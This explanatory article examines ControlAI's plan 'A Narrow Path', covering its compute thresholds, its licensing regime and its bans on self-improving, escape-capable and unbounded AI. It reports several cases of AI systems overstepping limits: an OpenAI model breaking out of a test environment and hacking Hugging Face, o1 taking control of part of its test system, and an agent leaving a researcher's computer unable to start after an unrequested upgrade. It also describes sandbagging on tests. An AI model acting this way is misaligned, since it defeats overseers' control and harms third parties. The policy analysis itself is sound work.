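# A Narrow Path: ControlAI's phased plan for compute limits, licensing and an international AI authority

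## What is A Narrow Path, and what problem is it meant to solve?

*A Narrow Path* is a policy plan to prevent the development of artificial superintelligence for at least 20 years and use that time to learn how to build powerful AI that people can control. The campaign group ControlAI published it in October 2024. Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport wrote it for policymakers. Its phases begin with national laws and limits on computing power, followed by international institutions to maintain those limits, and then a scientific programme.

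ControlAI is a non-profit that drafts bills, lobbies politicians, makes videos and runs public campaigns about the risks of AI. According to its *About Us* page, it operates as a company limited by guarantee in the United Kingdom and, in the United States, as a 501(c)(4), a tax category for non-profits that allows lobbying. Miotti founded and runs the group. Bilge is a policy researcher there, whose own profile also lists work on an AI treaty and the title of superforecaster, given to people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. The group's team page lists neither Kasten nor Newport.

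ControlAI sent out the plan in its newsletter on 2 October, according to Longterm Wiki's *ControlAI News*. Five days later, Miotti, Kasten and Bilge (2024) posted a summary, *A Narrow Path*, on the Alignment Forum, where AI safety researchers discuss one another's work. They explained that they had looked for another comprehensive plan to prevent extinction by AI, found none, and so wrote one.

### The premises

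In the Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, a podcast interview from the same month, Miotti defined artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI that is smarter than humans across a general range of tasks, and added that in many cases it could be smarter than all humans combined. A system somewhat better than a skilled professional at most things would meet the first description but fall far short of the second. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses a definition between the two, AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Miotti acknowledges that nobody can yet say at what level of intelligence AI becomes dangerous, because no science measures intelligence well enough. Regulators therefore have to rely on proxies, mainly computing power.

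A Narrow Path argues that companies are trying to build superintelligence, that nobody knows how to control it, and that it may arrive within 3 to 15 years. Miotti spoke of a handful of firms investing tens of billions of dollars, and soon hundreds of billions. The paper concludes that governments should prevent superintelligence until somebody knows how to control it.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about control. Developers build a large language model by running an optimisation process that adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs improve, rather than by writing it line by line. They find out afterwards what the system can do, sometimes as much as a year after testing it. The usual method for making such a system behave, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards answers that people like and penalises answers they dislike. Miotti compared it to using candy and a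 stick to train an animal one does not understand. Developers learn little from it about how the system represents what it has learned, or about what it will do in an unfamiliar setting. A firm that did solve the control problem would still face rivals, at home and abroad, that had not.

This claim is about what developers know now, and the problem may still be solvable. Miotti thinks developers could in principle demonstrate limits on what a general system will do, though perhaps not for the most extreme kinds of superintelligence, but he says nobody has done it yet. Geoffrey Irving, formerly a safety researcher at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, holds a milder view. He told Tom Reed that the companies' broadly similar plans for control could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher,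 went further in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, saying that nobody can really control AI systems now and that control gets harder as they surpass humans. He cited the 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a separate company.

That incident is good evidence that developers cannot reliably contain the systems they already have. It does not establish Miotti's prediction that everyone will die if anybody builds superintelligence soon, which Miotti acknowledged in the interview that some people doubt. The weaker claim may be enough for the plan, since few engineers would defend running a process that might kill everybody just because nobody had shown that it would.

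Some people who take superintelligence seriously draw the opposite lesson. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, a classification of expert views by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, including Miotti, describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first actor to create sufficiently advanced AI gains overwhelming strategic superiority. Anyone who believes that has a reason to hurry. Miotti answers that no country wins by building such a system first if no country can control it, so his answer depends entirely on the control premise.

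### A reader checks the introduction

A reader on the discussion forum LessWrong did what they called a quick spot check of the footnotes in the introduction to *A Narrow Path*, and judged that about half of the introduction's factual claims held up. The reader assessed whether each claim tried to describe the world accurately, with evidence or reasoning behind it, or served mainly to persuade.

The reader found two claims inadequately supported. A Narrow Path claims that recent history shows people can create an AI that rivals humanity, citing a March 2023 Scientific American article whose writer gave ChatGPT an IQ test and arrived at a score of 155. It also appeals to "reasonable" estimates of what it would take to build such a system, without giving a source. The reader thought the first claim was likely true and the second possibly true.

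Two claims passed the reader's check. The first is that the companies treat superintelligence as a matter of when, not if. A Narrow Path cites an essay by the chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive and an announcement of research grants. The second is that leading figures acknowledge a risk of extinction. For this, the paper cites politicians including Rishi Sunak and Ursula von der Leyen, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, and two open letters. It also cites a report by the consultancy Gladstone, but the reader thought this fell far short of showing that the US government recognises the risk.

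Accepting "when and not if" as supported by its sources seems generous. A commenter in the same discussion pointed out that the Anthropic employee wrote in a purely personal capacity, and that both sources contain hedges such as "I expect" and "could arrive". Taken literally, three of the four claims go further than their cited sources support.

Most of these problems weaken the citations but not the argument. The plan depends on companies trying to build superintelligence, which they can do without being certain of success. An odd source for what ChatGPT could do in 2023 has no bearing on what a later system might do. The unsupported cost estimate is more serious because it affects the choice of policy. If superintelligence costs hundreds of billions of dollars, only a few firms and states can attempt it, and inspectors know where to look. But if the cost falls far enough, limits on large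 data centres will cover few attempts.

The bigger gap is that the four claims do not include the premise about control. The reader noted that the introduction makes many more claims without support, considered this forgivable if later chapters supplied it, and left those chapters for later. The reader also found the text no worse in this respect than other pieces in the AI policy debate.

### Three to fifteen years, seen from 2026

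Miotti based the lower figure on estimates from people in the field, including Altman, who Miotti said had just suggested roughly three years or a little more. The upper figure allows for slower progress, where larger training runs stop producing gains and improvements come from better algorithms instead. Counted from the plan's publication, the range runs from late 2027 to late 2039.

Newer forecasts fall near the early end of Miotti's range. Irving expects full superintelligence in roughly two to three years. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario written as a recommendation to governments, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the United States and China did nothing to delay it. Both forecasts come from people who want governments to slow the race, and the AI Futures Project has changed its mind more than once. Its revised model of December 2025 put the full automation of coding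 about three to five years later than its earlier models had. The group defines that milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for the milestone moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the group's timelines slightly again. Changes that large justify a wide range like Miotti's, but they give little reason to plan around its late end. The group also defines superintelligence more strictly than Miotti's basic definition does, so AI would probably reach the plan's threshold before the dates the group forecasts.

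Miotti said in the interview that the exact date superintelligence arrives does not matter much, because an unsolved control problem is as dangerous in year 15 as in year 3. That is right about whether governments should act, but the date matters a great deal for whether they have time to act. He called even five to ten years a challenging deadline for governments, and granted that arrival in three would mean "real trouble". Two of those three years have passed. In September 2026, Miotti (2026) urged governments in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

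### Three phases and a 20-year target

Phase 0, Safety, is a set of laws, policies and new institutions that A Narrow Path calls on countries to adopt immediately. Its goal is to stop anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. It includes limits on computing power, a licensing system, and bans on particularly dangerous kinds of development, such as building AI systems that improve other AI systems.

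Phase 1, Stability, aims to keep those measures from collapsing. A country that restrains its own companies while others race ahead will soon question whether to continue, and a single rogue developer could undo everyone else's restraint. A Narrow Path therefore proposes an international system of oversight, with inspection and verification modelled on those for nuclear energy.

Phase 2 of the plan, Flourishing, aims to build what A Narrow Path calls transformative AI, meaning systems powerful enough to change science and the economy that remain tools under human control. It proposes that researchers first develop a science of intelligence, including ways to measure it, and engineering methods that make a system safe by design. Miotti says explicitly that transformative AI does not mean superintelligence.

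A Narrow Path aims to keep superintelligence from being built for 20 years. Miotti calls this number a "forcing function", an engineer's term for a constraint that compels people to do something they might otherwise put off. Policy proposals often promise only to help somewhat, which is hard to disprove. Setting a number meant that ControlAI had to ask whether it would really expect superintelligence to remain unbuilt for 20 years if governments adopted all of its measures. Miotti likened this to working through a mathematical proof, rather than having a general feeling that something will help at the margin. Critics can also test the plan against the number, since a way around the limits that takes eight years would show that the plan misses its target.

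The 20-year figure is a judgement with a safety margin, made without calculating how long the scientific problem will take. Miotti argued that governments are slow, and in this period they would have to pass national laws, negotiate international agreements, set up institutions and fund a new science. With a concerted effort, all that might take less than 20 years, but large projects overrun and this one must not. Some people Miotti knows think 20 years is too short. Other advocates of delay propose a shorter period. Axios' *First look* (2026), reporting on *AI 2040*, quoted its co-author Thomas Larsen as wanting development spread over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

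Miotti says the halt would not stop the rest of AI development, and he expects the vast majority of labour to be automated at current rates even without superintelligence. That expectation is in tension with his remark in the same interview that once machines are as generally capable as a human "we are in the danger territory", because they can then do AI research themselves. The halt would clearly permit narrow systems, such as one that reads medical scans, but a general system that can do most people's jobs is much closer to what it would prohibit.

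### Why the plan counts computation

Because nobody can measure intelligence directly, *A Narrow Path* relies heavily on measuring what goes into making it. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or data centre. FLOP relates to FLOP/s as distance does to speed, so any limit that confuses the two is meaningless.

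In a later brief for the United Kingdom, published in 2025, ControlAI suggested requiring one licence for training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and another for data centres running above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. A data centre exactly at its threshold would need 10⁸ seconds at full speed, or a little over three years, to complete a training run large enough to require a licence. Limiting the speed of hardware therefore also limits how quickly anyone could complete an unlicensed run above the training threshold.

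More computation has tended to produce more capable models because it lets developers train a larger model, use more data, or both. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between these quantities and a model's performance. Miotti accepts the laws as useful but stresses that they are observations with no underlying theory. Developers can use them to expect a more powerful system from ten times the computation, but not to predict at what point it will write code as well as a professional or become good at persuading people.

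Computation is also practical to regulate because it depends on advanced chips, which are physical, expensive and housed in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. Code and ideas, by contrast, cost almost nothing to copy, and an inspector cannot count them. Very few companies can make advanced chips. Those named in the interview are ASML, which makes the machines that print chips; TSMC, which manufactures the chips; and Nvidia, which designs them. Miotti compares chips to uranium, which makes nuclear programmes possible to monitor. Hardware might also do some of the monitoring. In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre describes a metering scheme in which a user receives permission for a fixed amount of computation and must ask again when it runs out, so an authority can switch off a model by withholding the next permission.

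Computation is an imperfect stand-in for capability, and Miotti listed several of its faults. Better methods can improve performance without more computation. Developers who adopted the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which changed how they divided computation between model size and training data, got much better models from the same total. Developers can also use computation after training by letting a finished model reason at length before it answers, as OpenAI's o1 had just shown when the plan appeared. A few months later, Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that lawmakers worldwide were relying on the link between capability and the scale of initial training just as evidence grew that the link might be weakening and companies were turning to reasoning instead.

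When the interviewer asked whether this defeats the whole approach, Miotti replied that it "challenges it, but it doesn't invalidate it". A Narrow Path was never meant to rely on compute limits alone. It was meant to provide what Miotti calls defence in depth, in which prohibitions on certain kinds of AI apply however much computation a developer uses.

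## What would the plan forbid outright?

Phase 0 of *A Narrow Path* starts from the principle "No superintelligence" and gives four conditions as necessary for safety. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted them in *AI #84* (2024), an issue of his newsletter on AI. Three of the conditions are outright prohibitions. No AI may improve other AIs, be capable of breaking out of its environment, or be "unbounded", meaning that its developer cannot show in advance what it will be unable to do. The plan would also ban building superintelligence on purpose. The fourth condition is that governments must limit the general intelligence of AI systems so that none becomes superhuman at general tasks, which the plan would do through licences and compute limits.

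### Building superintelligence on purpose

The plan would make it illegal to set out to build superintelligence. ControlAI calls most AI a beneficial tool but describes superintelligence as a "successor species", and it advises governments to treat it as an adversary to contain. A company that names superintelligence as its goal and trains models to reach it would clearly break this rule. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* cites the Chinese internet company Alibaba as an example of a firm with that explicit goal. A medical supplier whose model reads scans better than any radiologist would not break the rule, because the model is superhuman at only one task.

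Because the ban is based on intention, it doesn't require a measure of intelligence, and no good one exists. A prosecutor could use a company's plans, budgets and public statements as evidence long before anybody could test for superintelligence. But a company could stop using the word "superintelligence" and continue the same research. Another might build superintelligence unintentionally, since developers learn what a model can do only after training it.

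ControlAI also wants to restrict precursors, its term for developments that bring superintelligence within reach. *The Direct Institutional Plan*, which describes the group's later campaign, gives automated AI research and hacking as examples. *A Narrow Path* addresses much the same dangers with its rules against self-improvement and breakout.

### Why two of the rules protect the rest

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Miotti described the rules against self-improvement and breakout as foundations for everything else. He argued that an AI that can improve itself or break out of its environment can get past any other limits governments have set.

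The worry about self-improvement is much older than today's AI. Common Dreams, a news and opinion site, recounts that the English mathematician I. J. Good predicted in the 1960s that an "ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines". Each better machine could then design a better one still, a process known as recursive self-improvement. A regulator approves a model based on evidence about what it can do, and that evidence would quickly become outdated if the model improved itself or built a successor.

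Compute limits would also become less effective. Suppose, for illustration, that human researchers double the efficiency of training methods every year. After five years, a training run of a fixed size would produce a model that once needed 32 times as much computation. If AIs did the same research ten times as fast, this would take six months, and a limit that lawmakers had expected to last for years would be out of date before they could revise it. People would also struggle to oversee the research. Thousands of AIs working day and night would produce more code and notes than a human team could read, and a team that asked another AI for a summary would have to trust that AI.

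Breakout is dangerous because developers control an AI by controlling the computers it runs on. They decide what it can access, record what it does and can switch it off. They can't do this to a copy running on computers they don't control. Miotti compared such an AI to a prisoner who can open the cell door, which makes the cell useless.

His claim is convincing for very capable systems and much less so for weak ones. A coding assistant that suggests a small improvement to a training program has helped to improve another AI, but licences and compute limits still work. The rules are meant to stop this process early, before the other safeguards fail.

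Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI able to improve itself would have reason to fear a more capable system, for largely the same reasons that people do. The improved version might not share its goals. He concludes that self-improvement is less likely than most experts assume, and that regulators should put more effort into other risks.

Salib's argument is clever but does little to weaken the case for the rule. An AI could make itself faster, or run on more processors, without much risk to its goals. If it did learn to pass on its goals safely, those goals might not be ours. More importantly, the plan's rule also covers companies that use AI to build AI. Today's models write code for their successors because engineers tell them to, so the models' preferences matter much less than the argument requires.

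### AIs that can leave their environment

The plan would forbid AIs that can break out of their environment, whether or not they have tried. An AI's environment consists of the computers, files and networks that its developer allows it to use. Miotti would require companies to show that they are not building such models on purpose. A company that discovers the ability in one of its models would have to remove or restrain that ability, and if it cannot, the model "shouldn't be around". He wants outside inspectors to settle disputed cases, because people will always argue about what counts as breaking out.

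There was already a disputed case when the plan appeared. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that its reasoning model o1 had behaved unexpectedly in a computer security test. The exercise was faulty and could not be solved in the intended way, so the model gained control of part of the surrounding test system and solved it from there. Miotti said that the model had crossed one boundary but had never left the server. The incident was far from an escape, and the model was only trying to finish its task. It is still worrying, because an AI with no wish for freedom could bypass a safeguard for the same reason.

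Mowshowitz described a different kind of accident the same week the plan came out. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, asked an AI agent to connect to his desktop computer and then forgot about it. The agent connected, decided to upgrade the system software, and left the computer unable to start. The breakout rule would not cover this, because Shlegeris had given the agent all the access it used. Mowshowitz also expects many people to set AIs free on purpose, which a rule against escape would not prevent.

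He also thought that AIs were already close to being able to escape from a badly protected environment. That remark points to a problem with the definition, because the same model might be secure in one data centre and able to escape from another. Inspectors would have to judge the model and its environment together, and a company could comply by strengthening the environment instead of weakening the model. Miotti seems happy with this, since he says developers should build environments that make escape impossible.

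The 2026 incident that Kokotajlo cited, in which an OpenAI model left its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, was much more serious. The model had clearly crossed its limits, so inspectors would have had little to argue about. Docker, who interviewed Miotti, had suggested that companies might prevent breakouts out of self-interest. Miotti argued for a legal rule partly because competition and accidents would defeat even well-intentioned companies. The incident supports that argument, since OpenAI had no interest in its model attacking another firm. But a single break-in is far from the situation Miotti describes, in which no other safeguard works.

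The skills that let an AI break into a computer system also help defenders find weaknesses before criminals do. A strict rule against any model that could break out of an ordinary company network would therefore forbid some of the best tools for protecting such networks. Judging a model together with its environment reduces this problem, but only if developers can build environments that contain the model.

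### AIs without known limits

The plan would forbid developers from deploying an AI system without a safety justification, which is a documented argument that the system stays within stated limits. If a developer cannot provide one, the system counts as unbounded. Engineers in other dangerous industries similarly work out how their product might fail before they build it, for example by calculating how many cars a bridge can carry or how much pressure a power plant can withstand.

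Miotti's main example of a bounded system is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold is superhuman at this task but can produce only protein structures, so its developer can be very confident that it will not hack a computer, especially if nobody connects it to other tools. The same is true of a model trained only on pictures of cancer. Developers cannot say with similar confidence what a general chatbot will never do, because it has learned from text about almost everything, it can write programs, and companies connect it to the internet.

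Miotti disagreed with Docker's suggestion that "unbounded" simply means "general". Under the plan, developers would have to show that a general system lacks particular dangerous or illegal abilities, such as helping someone to develop biological weapons, but they would not have to predict everything about it. Miotti would let them choose the method. A developer might learn to read the model's internal workings well enough to prove the point, or might show that the training data contained no chemistry and that the model had not picked up any from other text.

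That second method would be difficult to use on a general model. Chemistry turns up in news reports, novels and school essays, and a model with internet access can look up whatever its training left out. *Bounded AI might be viable*, an essay on LessWrong, describes the broader aim as an AI that is capable enough at what people want from it and incapable enough at what is dangerous. AlphaFold shows that this can work when the wanted ability is narrow. It is much harder when the wanted and dangerous abilities overlap. In programming, for example, a model that is very good at finding bugs can also find ones to exploit.

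Testing alone cannot settle the matter either. In a passage that Mowshowitz reprinted, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, imagines builders who know no physics and test a bridge with a cart ten times heavier than any they expect. The bridge passes, but the builders still don't know what will happen when the wood rots or when soldiers march across in step. In 1850, a bridge at Angers in France collapsed under marching troops and 226 people died. Yudkowsky advises writing down every assumption that safety depends on and asking what could violate it, which is close to what a safety justification should contain. He warns that even a written list would not have saved builders who had never heard of resonance.

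Unlike a bridge, an AI model may deliberately perform worse in a test than it can, which researchers call sandbagging. Gideon Daniel Giftson T raised this problem in a critique of the plan, written for a 2025 policy hackathon and summarised in Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*. He found several of the plan's definitions vague and its rules on AI capabilities technically unsound. He proposed a moratorium on general AI until the tools for analysing it are adequate.

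The plan may already amount to such a moratorium. Miotti acknowledges that nobody has yet bounded a general system, so if regulators took the rule literally, they would have to keep new general chatbots off the market until somebody did. If they accepted good test results as a safety justification, companies could continue much as they do now. The effect depends on the standard of proof. Miotti asks for a very confident estimate rather than complete certainty, but even that seems out of reach today for a general model.

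The timing of the proof also matters. The model that hacked Hugging Face started out in a test environment, where a rule about deployment might not yet apply. Mowshowitz had warned in 2024 that a sufficiently capable model could be dangerous while its developer was still training or testing it. ControlAI's later *The Direct Institutional Plan* is stricter and would require companies to demonstrate that an AI will not use forbidden capabilities "before they run it". This would cover the period before deployment, but developers use test runs to find out what a model can do, so they would need another way to gather much of their evidence.

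### AIs that improve other AIs

A ban on AIs improving AIs could, if read literally, cover any programmer who uses software to improve other software. A Narrow Path coins the term "found systems" to avoid this, meaning AIs produced by mathematical optimisation and not written by hand, such as large language models. The programmer of a tax calculator chooses every rule in it and can read the code to see why it gave a certain answer, but nobody can read a language model that way.

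The rule forbids found systems from improving other found systems. People may still improve AIs, so it does not ban ordinary training. In the interview, Miotti went through several cases:

| Use of AI | Under the rule |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 considerably helps OpenAI to develop GPT-5 | Forbidden |
| An OpenAI researcher uses a language model to write code that improves the company's systems | An edge case, more dangerous the more work the model does |
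| Nvidia uses AI to design chips | Allowed |
| A company uses AI to transcribe a meeting about AI development | Allowed |
| Programmers use hand-written code to optimise other hand-written code | Allowed |

The plan's most surprising exemption is for chips. The week the plan appeared, Google DeepMind released AlphaChip, an AI for designing chips, and Mowshowitz pointed out that people would use those chips to build smarter AIs. AlphaChip is a found system and does contribute to better AI, though indirectly. The exemption still makes sense within the plan, because a chip is not an AI, people have to manufacture it, and the compute limits are supposed to restrict what anyone can do with it. But if those limits failed, the exemption would leave open a route to self-improvement.

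Read literally, the rule would cover another product from the same week, an OpenAI service that lets developers use the answers of its stronger models to train a smaller, cheaper one. In this technique, known as distillation, one found system plainly improves another, although the smaller model will usually be weaker than the larger one. A hospital programmer who asks a chatbot to help improve a tumour detector might also break the letter of the rule without bringing superintelligence any closer. Miotti expects the courts to deal with edge cases, but there would be a great many of them.

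### Is the rule too costly?

The rule met opposition as soon as the summary of *A Narrow Path* was posted. One commenter wrote that it was not worth including in a safety plan because it would add little protection beyond the other conditions and would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to be useful. The commenter preferred a less demanding plan built on the other three conditions, with more policies that respond to problems as they appear.

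The authors replied that the definition of found systems had solved much of the problem. They said the rule would apply to only a very small subset of AI activities and leave most innocuous software alone. The critic then asked whether the definition covered nearly all useful AI, including ChatGPT, whose internal numbers come from this kind of optimisation. If so, the critic said, the rule was "still fairly onerous". The authors did not answer this in the thread.

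The critic is right that ChatGPT is a found system, as are nearly all the AI products that people now pay for. But the rule only forbids using found systems to improve other found systems, so it doesn't affect someone who asks ChatGPT to draft a letter or explain a contract. *A Narrow Path* is therefore right that the rule leaves most activities alone, though the definition alone does not ensure this. The rule mainly restricts AI developers, whose work consists of improving found systems.

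The critic's alternative may not be less restrictive. It keeps the condition against unbounded AIs, which could prevent companies from deploying any new general chatbot, whereas the self-improvement rule would restrict only what a company's own engineers did with its chatbot and would let the company keep selling it to the public.

### Laboratory practice in 2026

In 2024, Miotti said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called recursive self-improvement too dangerous for the company to attempt, but that OpenAI and Anthropic were using their models to speed up their engineers' work on the next ones. Companies now talk about this openly. Common Dreams quotes Altman in 2025 describing "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on a feedback loop in which one generation of AI builds the next.

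Models have become good enough to make this plausible. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a model must fix real bugs in open-source software. Scores rose from the low single digits to near the maximum in two years. In another test, models try to reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the test fifteen months later. These tests measure skills that AI research requires, though repeating a published experiment is much easier than thinking of a good new one.

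In 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, found good evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research. It was much less certain how far this would accelerate AI or what risks it would bring.

Miotti's clear case of what the plan would forbid was an older model that considerably helps to build its successor. A model that writes a large share of its successor's code would surely count. Common Dreams reports that Anthropic planned to use a model called Mythos Preview to build the next one, and that other leading companies are also increasingly automating AI research. If the report is right, these companies are doing what the plan would forbid.

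### Could governments still apply it?

A total ban would stop AI research in its current form. Engineers could go back to writing code by hand, as nearly all of them did a few years ago, but they would work more slowly and have to maintain a lot of code that AI had already written. ControlAI would welcome this at companies trying to build superintelligence, since its plan tells them to stop anyway, but it is difficult to avoid disrupting everyone else's work too.

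Mowshowitz doubted in 2024 that anyone could draw the line. A software engineer with an AI assistant is already much more productive than one without, and he asked at what point more of this help becomes something different. One possible answer is to forbid only research that AI carries out without people. Companies could quickly get around such a rule by having an employee approve hundreds of changes a day without understanding them.

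Weston and Foerster (2025), both at Meta, warn in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* that self-improving AI is "fraught with danger" and recommend that people and AIs do AI research together as a safer route. A ban on fully autonomous research would allow this, but the plan would not, because the collaboration is meant to accelerate AI research and end in a form of superintelligence. The disagreement is about whether people who take part in the research can also control where it leads, since their presence offers little protection if they cannot follow what the AIs are doing.

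Regulators could also measure how much AI speeds up research and step in above a certain rate, but for now they lack the information. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* notes that much of the best evidence remains inside the companies, and recommends that they disclose more about how much research they automate, how they manage the risks and what has gone wrong. Governments would also have to agree on a threshold. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, a project to develop such thresholds, reports broad agreement that these systems need a new kind of oversight but no consensus on what it should be.

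The most practical version of the ban would probably apply to projects. It would forbid companies to use found systems in developing new general models, including their training code, training data and algorithms, but allow every other use. This matches Miotti's clear case of GPT-4 and GPT-5, and it would not affect the hospital programmer. Companies already control which employees can use which systems, so inspectors could check the records of the few laboratories that train the largest models. They would almost certainly notice if a laboratory had thousands of agents running experiments, though they would miss an engineer who asked a chatbot for ideas at home. Most users of AI would notice no immediate difference, but the leading laboratories would have to change much of how they now work.

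## How would national licensing work?

*A Narrow Path* proposes that a regulator in each country enforce its prohibitions. The regulator would decide who may train powerful AI, who may run large data centres, and what other companies may build with the trained AI. Nobody could start a large training run without its permission.

### The regulator

A Narrow Path asks that regulators be adequately independent of political decisions, so that a minister cannot step in to protect a favoured company. ControlAI later wrote briefs that adapt the idea to particular countries. For the United States, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes turning the AI Safety Institute into a separate agency. The institute, a testing body in the Department of Commerce, has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The president would nominate the new agency's commissioners and the Senate would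 confirm them. Their terms would end in different years, and neither party could hold more than a bare majority of the seats. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, works in much the same way.

ControlAI accepts that Congress might prefer to leave the agency in the Commerce Department or move it to another department, such as Energy. It advises against putting the agency in the Defense Department or an intelligence agency, because legal limits on their dealings with Americans would make it hard to work with American AI companies.

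These arrangements offer less independence than they seem to. Staggered terms protect commissioners only if the president cannot dismiss them early, and the brief has no rule about dismissal. In March 2025, President Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, which has a similar structure. In the British version of the brief, ControlAI calls the regulator independent but places it under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also promotes the British AI industry. It is even more doubtful that a regulator could be independent in China.

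The regulator's powers would be unusually broad. It could stop a training run or an entire project, permanently revoke a company's licence, have the responsible team fired and prosecute individuals. In extreme cases it could dissolve the company and auction its assets. In a version of the brief written for any country, ControlAI adds the power to delete a company's AI systems.

Penalties this severe make sense if ControlAI is right about the danger. A company that expects to earn hundreds of billions from a forbidden model might treat a fine as a cost of doing business, but the threat of prison would probably deter its executives. Dissolving a company safely would be harder, because the forbidden model could be its most valuable asset, and the regulator would have to delete it before auctioning the rest.

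An AI Security Board of experts would set the licence thresholds and could order a model or product to be shut down. A separate group of scientists would advise the board. ControlAI does not explain how the board and the commissioners would divide their authority, so a disagreement between them could delay action in an emergency.

### Three licences

ControlAI's briefs describe these licences:

| Licence | Who needs it | What the applicant must do |
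|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers planning a training run above 10²⁵ FLOP | Submit a detailed plan for managing risks, including how to shut the system down |
| Compute | Cloud providers and data centres operating above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | Track their hardware and identify their customers |
| Application | Developers building a product on a licensed model | Keep any changes to the model within the safety rules and, in the United States, declare the product's purpose and sector |

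Miotti proposed a second trigger in the Future of Life Institute interview, to catch models that improve without extra computation. Governments would give AIs the same tasks as remote workers, and an AI that outperformed the workers would be treated as having crossed the compute threshold. He thinks real work is a better test than the usual benchmarks, which developers quickly learn to beat, and he wants economists to help design the test.

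Nobody can run this test until the model exists. A company might train a model believing it needs no licence, then find that the model outperforms remote workers and that it should have applied months earlier. The law could require the company to stop using the model until it had a licence, but the regulator would have lost its chance to review the training. The company would also have a reason to test the model badly, or not at all.

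### From application to release

Suppose a company called Tern wants to train a general-purpose model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to need a training licence. Before starting, Tern would have to send the regulator a detailed plan for managing the model's risks during development and in its intended use, including a procedure for shutting the system down if the risk becomes unacceptable. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, leading companies promised to decide for themselves which risks they would not accept. A Narrow Path would instead set those limits for Tern through its own prohibitions.

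Tern might not get past this stage, since nobody has yet bounded a general system. The American brief states the rule on unbounded AI backwards, evidently by mistake. Read literally, it allows companies to develop a system only if nobody can make a robust safety case for it.

If Tern gets its licence, ControlAI wants the regulator to keep checking the model during training, but does not specify how. Inspectors might ask Tern to pause at agreed points and test the unfinished model. If the model proved able to break out of its test environment, the regulator could stop the run until Tern removed or contained that ability. If Tern carried on in secret, it could lose its licence and its managers could face prosecution.

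Some advocates of regulation would leave Tern alone until it had finished training. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, published an argument for giving regulators the power to pause deployment. They could test a finished model before its general release, much as they stress-test banks, but could not interfere while the company trained and refined it. This would leave developers much freer to experiment, but the regulator would have no say over accidents during testing, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

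After training, Tern must produce a safety justification before it can release the model. Other companies can then apply to build on it. An accounting firm that wants the model to answer tax questions needs an application licence, which the regulator would grant automatically if the product resembled one already licensed and added no significant abilities. If the firm later retrained the model to file returns and move money by itself, it would probably need a full review and might also need approval from the financial regulator.

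In the United States, declaring a purpose and sector is meant to close a loophole that would arise if AI were regulated separately in each industry, as some members of Congress would prefer. Under that approach, a company could build a dangerous general-purpose model and seek approval only for its use in tax advice, without anyone reviewing what else the model could do.

The briefs set no deadline for these decisions and describe no way to appeal them. Tern could lose a lot of money if it had already reserved thousands of chips and the regulator took six months to reply.

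### What a cloud provider must do

Tern rents 10,000 chips from a cloud provider called Halden, which needs a compute licence of its own. Halden has to track its hardware so the regulator can find out how many chips it has and where they are. It must also identify its customers, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. Before renting to Tern, Halden would presumably confirm who owns the company, what it wants the chips for, and whether it has a training licence.

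Ownership matters because a developer could otherwise hide a large run by splitting it among companies it owns. Five such companies might each rent a fifth of the necessary chips without attracting attention. If they used five different providers, Halden would see only its own customer, and the regulator would need reports from all five to notice the pattern. Like other providers, Halden knows how many chips Tern uses and for how long, but it cannot easily tell what Tern is computing.

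In an emergency, the regulator can call on Halden, Tern or both to shut the model down. While the model is still in training, Halden can cut off Tern's chips. After release, copies may be running at several providers, and each provider would have to find and stop its own copies. If Tern had published the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, anybody with enough hardware could run it, and no provider would have a complete list of users.

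### Who should hold the switch?

A commenter on the plan's summary pointed out that companies might be slow to shut down a model because of the cost. Thousands of businesses that depend on the model could sue Halden and Tern, who might wait for more evidence while the danger grew. The commenter suggested giving the shutdown switch to the regulator and letting companies sue for damages if the regulator used it needlessly.

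The same commenter then noticed that A Narrow Path also calls for controls built into the chips, which seems to be the plan's answer. These controls could let a regulator act directly. Companies would carry out shutdowns only until enough chips had them.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a way to build them with cryptographic keys, similar to Aguirre's metering scheme. When a chip uses up its key, it shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until its operator obtains another.

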